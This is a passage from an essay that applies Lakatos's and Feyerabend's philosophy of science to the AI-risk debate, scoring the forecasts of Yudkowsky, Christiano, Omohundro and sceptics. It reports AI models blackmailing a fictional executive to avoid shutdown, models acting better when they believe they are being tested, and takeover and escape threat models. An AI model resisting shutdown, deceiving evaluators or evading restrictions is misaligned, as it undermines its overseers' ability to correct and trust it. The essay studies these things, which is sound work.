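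By Zahar's definition, what people enjoy sexually can support evolutionary psychology even though everyone already knew it, because Darwin didn't design natural selection to explain it. Expected utility theory gets little credit for implying that people want some things more than others, because its inventors set out to describe how people choose. Yudkowsky's better example is that evolution shaped humans to run around the savanna, and they also went to the moon. This shows that problem-solving skill can carry over to very unfamiliar settings, but someone who thinks AI will be safe can accept that too.

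I think Ngo wins this exchange, but his argument justifies less confidence in the theory without refuting it. Yudkowsky partly agrees. He said that if his theory were like thermodynamics, he would rule out a good outcome the way one rules out a perpetual motion machine. Instead, he was watching for a "miracle", meaning a helpful surprise. He put the chance that one would save us at under 10%, mostly because he thought people were unprepared to use it.

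### The route Yudkowsky missed

In the same conversation, Yudkowsky discussed his own record, including a 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, an economist who doubted that AI would improve quickly. Yudkowsky's main argument had been recursive self-improvement, in which an AI makes itself smarter and then uses its greater intelligence to do so again. He told Ngo that he had concentrated on this and missed a more boring way for Hanson to be wrong, which was that developers could get powerful AI by using much more computing power. He called this a foreseeable mistake but said his arguments about self-improvement weren't false: "Other things were also true and those things happened first."

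Ngo answered that the original argument needed an unstated premise, that nothing else would make self-improvement much less relevant, and that with this premise included the argument was wrong. Yudkowsky said "Sure" and added that he had learned to state such premises out loud. Ngo then pointed out that the argument for extinction needs a similar premise, so another surprise on the scale of deep learning could undermine it too. Yudkowsky agreed that such a surprise might come, but objected to counting on one that would bring the particular benefit we need.

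In Lakatos's terms, Yudkowsky replaced part of the protective belt and kept the hard core. Lakatos allows this but doesn't count it as progress until the new version predicts something. The exchange also bears on the complaint by Barnett and colleagues that Yudkowsky and Soares concede nothing when surprised, because Yudkowsky did concede an error here, though he didn't think it affected the conclusion.

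### Scoring the warnings

As Kokotajlo points out, a successful prediction favours one research programme over a rival only if the rival didn't make the same prediction.

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in "The Basic AI Drives" (2008) that sufficiently advanced AI systems would try to protect themselves and acquire resources unless their designers counteracted this. A switched-off system can't achieve its goals, whatever they are. In 2025 models blackmailed a fictional executive who was about to shut them down. Omohundro made the prediction 17 years earlier, so the behaviour is a novel fact on either definition. Andreessen's view that software doesn't want anything gave no reason to expect it.

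But a rival explanation predicts the same behaviour. Models learn from human writing, which is full of stories about machines that fight to survive. Anthropic reduced blackmail by training models on different stories, which supports this explanation. Omohundro's own work is part of that writing, so his prediction may have helped to make itself true, which can't happen with predictions in astronomy. His prediction also fits Anthropic's report that its later, more capable models never blackmail, because he made an exception for systems whose designers counteract the tendency. I would give Omohundro credit for predicting the behaviour, but much less for his explanation of it.

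The philosopher Nick Bostrom warned in *Superintelligence* (2014) that an AI with bad goals might behave well while it was weak, and turn on people only once they couldn't stop it. There is now evidence for part of this. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed much less often when it said it was being tested. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports Christiano's view that AI systems already adjust their behaviour to what they think an evaluator is looking for. But anyone who thinks training teaches models to please whoever grades them would expect that too. Bostrom's prediction differs in including a later betrayal, which nobody has observed.

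One of Yudkowsky's own predictions in the 2021 conversation was that GDP would stay on its previous trend until the world ended. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) says that AI has so far had no large effect on GDP, but that most forecasters expected this. Yudkowsky wouldn't have counted an AI-driven rise as a failure anyway. He said he wouldn't "get to yell 'what happened?' at reality" if one occurred, because some valuable task might turn out not to need very general AI.

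Soares, who was moderating, tried to pin down a related prediction by suggesting that Yudkowsky seemed confident, based on his model, that there would be no long "half-capable" period between shallow pattern-matching and dangerous, highly goal-directed AI. Ngo hoped for such a period because people could use it to learn how to align AI. Yudkowsky replied that such a period was "allowed". His model mainly ruled out AI reaching some level and staying there for ten years while businesses adopted it widely enough to change the GDP trend. In November he added that even five years of using such systems to raise GDP dramatically would very pleasantly surprise him.

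Five years later, AI can do a lot of useful work and people are still in charge. That looks more like the world Ngo hoped for, and it fits Christiano's expectation of substantial progress before any runaway self-improvement. But it isn't an outcome Yudkowsky said he ruled out, because systems have kept improving instead of staying at one level, and GDP hasn't left its trend. Gradualists deserve some credit for this, and Yudkowsky deserves little, since he allowed for the outcome but didn't predict it.

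His clearest statement was that he expected AI to kill everyone before companies commercialised self-driving cars. Companies now sell driverless taxi rides, so he was wrong, but he had already withdrawn the statement by then. In November 2021 he called it incautious and suggested replacing "expect" with "would not be the least bit surprised if", which makes it a claim that no outcome could contradict.

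He did make one prediction that rules out a specific outcome. He thought nobody could get an AI to build a system that makes two strawberries identical down to the cells without the world ending. Nobody has come close to testing this.

### Scoring the sceptics

The sceptics' programme comes in at least two versions, and the one that expected slow progress has done badly. Todd compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events) and the public had underestimated AI most. Experts had also underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI wouldn't solve a famous open mathematical problem until about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems.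 The AI critic Gary Marcus had called this kind of progress "pure fantasy" when Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted it in 2025.

Todd has a stake in this dispute, because he argued in early 2025 that human-level AI by 2030 was a real possibility. But he also scores his own forecasts, and he underestimated the pace of progress. He predicted that AI would get 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% by September. These results are novel facts in Lakatos's original sense, because most rivals expected something else, and they favour people who predicted fast progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI development, came closer than most. By its creators' count, events have moved 70–90% as fast as it described.

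These successful forecasts came from the protective belt, though. Someone who thinks AI will soon be brilliant and do as its developers intend could have made the same forecasts about mathematics and revenue, so getting them right is no evidence for the training claim.

Supporters of the other version of the programme accept fast progress and say developers will make AI safe by finding and fixing problems as they go. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a safety researcher quoted in Transformer, wrote that developers can get alignment wrong repeatedly, survive and learn from the mistakes, which makes alignment much easier than people had feared. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, says developers can improve safeguards step by step along with their models. This version has a better record, since developers have released many generations of models, some have misbehaved, and people have survived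 and fixed some of the problems. Yudkowsky's side had put much less hope in such a period.

The programme gets less credit for how well models understand human values. As late as 2019, leading researchers were debating whether AI could ever learn them. Training on human text then taught models a good deal about what people value, but this surprised optimists too, so neither side predicted it. This understanding also doesn't settle the training claim, since a model can know what people want without having that as its goal.

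This version has not yet faced its hardest test. Leike says researchers are doing alignment "on easy mode" because their models aren't really superhuman yet. Researchers also have to see problems to fix them, which is harder if models behave better when they think someone is testing them. The programme most clearly rules out a first failure so bad that nobody can recover from it, so the decisive evidence against the programme would come too late to use. The same is true of the decisive evidence for believers' catastrophe claim.

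### Changed minds

Several researchers have revised their estimates because of what they've seen. Transformer reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his probability of human extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. He thinks current models are more aligned than he expected. Garriga-Alonso left his safety job because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work. These revisions concern the training claim, and they show that at least some people who worry about AI treat good behaviour as evidence.

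By contrast, Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training AI from human feedback and recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (Wells 2026, *Driverless*). By takeover he means that AI systems pursue their own goals and people can no more stop them than an ordinary person could stop the US military. Days later, he put the risk over the next year nearer to 10% than 1%, and the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers don't slow down (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

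A takeover requires AI that is both powerful and badly aligned, so good behaviour from current models lowers the risk while faster progress raises it. Dalrymple and Christiano are therefore not simply disagreeing about the same evidence. Christiano, the gradualist whose arguments Ngo had cited in 2021, has not become an optimist even though his view of progress has held up fairly well.

He has also said that recent months look roughly like what we might expect shortly before something very bad, according to *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026). Ngo's question applies to him as well. The remark would carry more weight with a list, written beforehand, of what we should see in the months before something very bad and what we should see if nothing very bad is coming.

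Christiano's numbers are easier to score, some more than others. Suppose he gives takeover a 10% chance over the next year and a sceptic gives it 1%. They then give a safe year 90% and 99%, so a safe year would favour the sceptic by a factor of only 1.1. A year without superintelligence would be stronger evidence against his one-in-three estimate, at least if developers haven't slowed down, but that would again test the timeline, not whether training works.

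## Feyerabend on whether science needs fixed rules

Lakatos gave up on judging single theories but still thought he could state rules for judging a series of them. His friend Paul Feyerabend (1924–1994), who had studied under Popper in London, thought any such rule would sometimes hinder science. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Feyerabend*, he broke with Popper's school in December 1967, after hearing Lakatos lecture on Popper's method. In 1970 Lakatos urged him to write his strange ideas down and promised a reply for the same book. Lakatos died in 1974 before writing it, and Feyerabend published his half alone the next year.

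In the third edition of *Against Method*, Feyerabend (1993) argues that for every rule of method there are circumstances in which scientists do better to break it, or even to do the opposite. He has sensible rules in mind, such as not making ad hoc changes and not defending a hypothesis that contradicts solid experimental results. He thinks the Copernican revolution and several other great advances happened only because people broke rules like these. He admits that historical examples can make his claim about every rule plausible but can't prove it.

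### The stone and the tower

Anyone who said that the earth turns had to explain why a stone dropped from a tower lands at its foot. If the earth turns, the tower moves east while the stone is in the air, so the stone should land far to the west. At the latitude of Pisa the ground would be moving at about 335 metres per second, and a stone takes about 3.2 seconds to fall 50 metres, so it should miss the tower by about a kilometre. The astronomer Tycho Brahe found this objection convincing, and Galileo had set out the same argument in an early work.

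Galileo later agreed that everyone sees the stone fall straight down, but he denied that this shows how it really moves. The moon seems to follow a person walking down a street at night, and nobody concludes that it does. The objection assumed that a stone that appears to fall straight really does. Feyerabend calls this kind of assumption a natural interpretation, an idea so closely tied to an observation that people don't notice they are making it. It is an auxiliary hypothesis of the kind Duhem described, but it is harder to find because it is part of the report of what happened.

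Galileo replaced it with the idea that we don't notice motion we share with everything around us. He imagined an artist who draws on a sheet of paper throughout a voyage from Venice to the far end of the Mediterranean. The pen's real path is one long curve across the sea with tiny wiggles in it. The drawing shows only the wiggles, because the pen, the paper and the ship share the rest of the motion. In the same way, the stone, the tower and the onlooker move east together, so the onlooker sees only the fall.

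This removed the objection but gave no evidence that the earth moves, since by Galileo's account the stone would appear to fall the same way whether or not the earth moved. Feyerabend stresses that Galileo had no complete physics to replace Aristotle's and no independent support for his new assumption. He thinks Galileo hid this with propaganda, by presenting a new idea as something his readers had always known and only had to remember.

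The new assumption was testable, however. It predicted that a stone dropped from the mast of a moving ship would land at the foot of the mast, and in 1640 the French philosopher Pierre Gassendi tried this on a galley and found that it did. So although Galileo broke with naive falsificationism, he arguably followed Popper's rule about new auxiliaries.

### The telescope

Feyerabend's case is stronger on the telescope. If Copernicus was right, the disc of Venus should look about forty times larger at its nearest than at its farthest, but to the naked eye it hardly changes. The telescope showed the predicted change, but in 1610 nobody had a good reason to trust a telescope pointed at the sky.

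The telescope worked on earth, where guests on a hill in Rome used one to count the windows of a palace sixteen miles away. But scholars commonly believed that the heavens were made of different matter, and nobody could check the image of a star by looking at the star up close. Galileo demonstrated his telescope to two dozen professors in Bologna in April 1610. One witness reported that it worked wonderfully on things below but gave false images of the heavens, where some single stars appeared double. It enlarged the moon a great deal and the stars very little. Galileo said he had built it through a deep study of the theory of refraction, yet months later he was still asking a friend for a copy of Johannes Kepler's book on optics.

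Feyerabend concludes that Galileo supported one refuted view, that the earth moves, with another, that telescopes show the sky as it is, and that science benefited. A rule against relying on unproven instruments would have stopped Galileo in 1610, but not for long, because the Jesuit astronomers in Rome confirmed his main observations the following spring. This episode supports giving new ideas some time before holding them to the usual standards, which is a more modest conclusion than Feyerabend's.

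### Why a theory needs rivals

Feyerabend also wanted scientists to develop theories that contradict the accepted one, even while the accepted one is doing well. He argued that some facts that refute a theory can be discovered only with the help of a rival theory.

Feyerabend's example is Brownian motion, the endless jiggling of tiny particles in a still liquid. The second law of thermodynamics, as physicists first understood it, implies that nothing can keep doing work by drawing heat from a liquid that is the same temperature throughout. A Brownian particle does this on a tiny scale. But nobody could have shown this just by watching the particle. They would have had to measure its exact path, the energy it used to push through the liquid and the heat the liquid lost, and he says such precise measurements are impossible.

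The refutation came through the kinetic theory, a rival account on which heat is the motion of molecules. In 1905 Einstein used it to calculate how far the particles should drift. Let x be a particle's displacement in one direction after time t, and let D be a constant that depends on the temperature, the thickness of the liquid and the size of the particle. Then:

average of x² = 2Dt

A particle should therefore take four times as long to drift twice as far. Jean Perrin checked this with a microscope and a clock, and his measurements agreed with the formula.

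Feyerabend says he is only guessing that people would have dismissed Brownian motion as an oddity without the kinetic theory, and one example can't show how often refuting facts stay hidden. Still, there is a similar, small-scale case in AI research. Anthropic's researchers tried to reduce blackmail with different stories because they took the role-play explanation seriously. Someone who asked only whether the models had bad goals would have had little reason to try this.

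### What "anything goes" meant

Feyerabend's best-known slogan is "anything goes", but he said it wasn't a principle he held. He called it "the terrified exclamation of a rationalist who takes a closer look at history". He argued that anyone who insists on a rule no great scientist ever broke will end up with one that permits everything. He thought every rule has limits, which researchers find by working on particular problems. He didn't think all rules were useless or want scientists to replace their rules with the opposite ones.

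Feyerabend drew conclusions about more than science. Tsou, in *Feyerabend’s Realism and Expansion of Pluralism in the 1970s*, describes how he at first accepted a criterion like Popper's for separating science from non-science, and valued myths and metaphysics only as a source of criticism for science. From the mid-1960s he rejected the criterion and treated myths and metaphysics as full alternatives to science. In *Against Method* he defends voodoo and traditional Chinese medicine, but gives far less evidence than he does in discussing Galileo.

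Feyerabend also concluded, with better support, that calling a procedure unscientific doesn't by itself show that its results are wrong, since scientists have succeeded by many different procedures. He would not have given much weight to Andreessen's complaint that the AI risk position is "non-scientific".

### The dispute with Lakatos

Feyerabend jokingly dedicated *Against Method* to Lakatos as a "fellow-anarchist", but he had a serious objection in mind. Lakatos allowed scientists to stay with a degenerating programme because it might recover, and Feyerabend asked for how long. If the standards set a deadline, they would end some programmes that would have recovered, and so exclude good science, as Lakatos had accused Popper's standards of doing. If they set no deadline, scientists could carry on forever and the standards would forbid nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's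 entry on Lakatos compares standards with no deadline to a police force that can call people criminals but can't arrest anyone.

Lakatos replied that his standards appraise programmes and don't tell anyone what to work on. Scientists may stay with a losing programme as long as they publicly admit its record. In a 1971 paper on the history of science, he went further and said that journal editors should refuse papers from degenerating programmes and that foundations should refuse to fund them. This gives the standards some force but brings back the first problem, because a programme without journals or money will probably never recover. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Lakatos threatened in his surviving letters to take Feyerabend to pieces but gave no developed answer in them, and it describes the problem as still open.

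Feyerabend seems right that Lakatos's theory gives no deadline for abandoning a failing research programme. But a public record of a programme's successes and failures is still useful, because outsiders can use it to judge how far to trust the programme. Whether anyone should work on it is a separate question. A funder can accept that a programme is losing to its rivals and still give it a little money in case it recovers. In the AI debate, the duty to admit failures applies equally to Yudkowsky and to the sceptics who expected slow progress.

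### Dangers that current methods may not show

Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, consider the possibility that AI is a real danger that science cannot yet examine. They discuss the hypothesis that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, would lead to human extinction, but take no position on whether it is true. Testing it by experiment would be reckless, so they ask what a mathematical model would have to contain to be informative about it.

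They illustrate their approach with a rocket that points straight at the moon. Bob says it will miss, because the moon will have moved by the time the rocket gets there. A model in which the moon stands still can't show whether Bob is right, however accurate it is in other ways. Kovarik and colleagues go through a standard argument for extinction in the same way and arrive at five conditions:

1. Somebody must have tried to make the model reasonably realistic.
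2. The things people care about can't be basic parts of it. If the AI simply chooses between actions labelled "help" and "harm", the model leaves out the difficulty of specifying what we want.
3. The AI must be able to alter or dismantle almost anything.
4. Some outcomes must represent human extinction.
5. The AI must have a way round restrictions, for example by copying itself, acting through others or doing something its designers didn't foresee.

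A rigorous answer also requires a model simple enough for experts to find strategies that are provably close to the best. They can do this for some versions of poker, but nothing in poker resembles dismantling the world. The real world meets all five conditions but is far too complicated to solve. Because each condition makes a model more complicated, Kovarik and colleagues suggest that extinction from AI might be invisible to existing scientific methods, whether or not the risk is real.

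They don't prove that a suitable model is impossible, and they allow that researchers could split the problem into parts and study each with a simpler model. Testing the training claim and the power-seeking claim separately is one way to do this. If they are right about the whole problem, though, sceptics can't rule out the danger with a model that is unable to show it.

Adam Shimi, who studies the methods of AI alignment research, compares the field to curing a disease that hasn't appeared yet. Scientists normally test predictions, and engineers build things, watch them fail and fix them, but nobody can do either directly with a system that doesn't exist. He therefore thinks the field needs several kinds of evidence, including experiments on today's models and arguments like those of theoretical computer science.

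One of his examples is a theorem about power-seeking by Alex Turner and colleagues. If you take any goal and shuffle which outcomes it rewards in every possible way, then in environments with certain symmetries, the best strategy for most of the resulting goals includes seeking power. This suggests that harmless goals are rare and that developers would have to aim carefully to get one. As Shimi points out, it doesn't mean that every goal leads to power-seeking, or that developers pick goals at random from the shuffled set. The theorem doesn't cover how accurately training instills the goal developers intend, so the claim about training still needs evidence from real systems.

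Shimi also complains that Popper, Feyerabend and Thomas Kuhn, the historian of scientific revolutions, all looked for a few general rules when the right method depends on the field. Physicists often guess that an unknown relationship follows a simple curve, and they are often right, but Shimi thinks the same guess would fail for advanced machine learning. His complaint is a little unfair to Feyerabend, who also warns that procedures that worked in the past can cause havoc elsewhere. But Feyerabend gives AI researchers little of the guidance they need on which methods suit which problems.

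### Permission to pursue an idea

None of this makes the AI risk claims more likely to be true. Feyerabend's cases show that it was reasonable to work on Copernicus's theory in 1610 despite the evidence against it, not that it was reasonable to be sure of it. Galileo is also a selected example, since many other people have defended a theory against the evidence, and we have forgotten most of them because they were wrong.

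On Feyerabend's view, sceptics about AI risk may also keep developing their ideas while the evidence looks bad. They might think that intelligence will soon run into hard limits, or that AI systems never really have goals. If he is right about Brownian motion, people who believe the risk claims should want sceptics to do this, because a detailed rival theory may reveal facts that nobody would otherwise look for.

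Being free to pursue a theory doesn't give anyone the right to run dangerous experiments to test it. Galileo's telescope put no bystanders at risk, but Kovarik and colleagues point out that even indirect evidence about extinction typically requires building powerful AI, which adds to the danger if the danger is real.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Feyerabend proposed in *Science in a Free Society* (1978) that juries of laypeople should supervise experts. He argues in *Against Method* that if there is no reliable recipe for success, scientists have no special way to tell beforehand which projects will work, and "only know more details". He adds that people should take part in decisions that affect their lives. His argument would apply both to a company that says its next model is safe to build and to safety researchers who say nobody should build it.

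The weakness of relying on a jury is that the technical details may be decisive. A jury can't settle by vote whether a test would expose an AI's bad goals. Feyerabend concedes that political control of science can go wrong, as it did when Trofim Lysenko, a biologist backed by Stalin, drove genetics out of Soviet science. A jury is better placed to judge how much risk people should accept and what each expert stands to gain.

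### Should we drop the question?

If the sciences have no method in common, it may not be worth asking which claims count as scientific. Laudan, who replied to Quine that logic permits many unreasonable things, came to this view through a court case. In 1982 an American judge struck down an Arkansas law that required schools to teach creationism alongside evolution, partly because creationism wasn't falsifiable. Laudan disliked creationism but thought this reason was wrong. Creationists make many testable claims, for example about the age of the earth. Those claims have failed their tests, and calling them untestable shields them from that criticism.

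In "The Demise of the Demarcation Problem" (1983), Laudan argued that philosophers since Aristotle had failed to find a feature that all sciences share and everything else lacks, because the fields we call sciences differ too much from one another. Popper's criterion counts any claim that observation could refute as scientific, including the claim that the earth is flat. Laudan concluded that "unscientific" mostly expresses disapproval, and that we should ask how good the evidence for each claim is.

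The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci replied in 2013 that Laudan had set the standard too high by demanding a strict definition. Nobody can list the features that all games and only games share, but we still know chess is a game. Pigliucci proposed comparing fields by how much evidence they have and how well developed their theories are. Particle physics scores high on both and astrology scores low on both, while string theory has elaborate mathematics but little evidence. He also thought the distinction matters in practice, because people can be hurt when they mistake a pseudoscience for medicine. His proposal makes room for fields that are partly scientific, but placing a field on his scale still requires first asking Laudan's question about the evidence.
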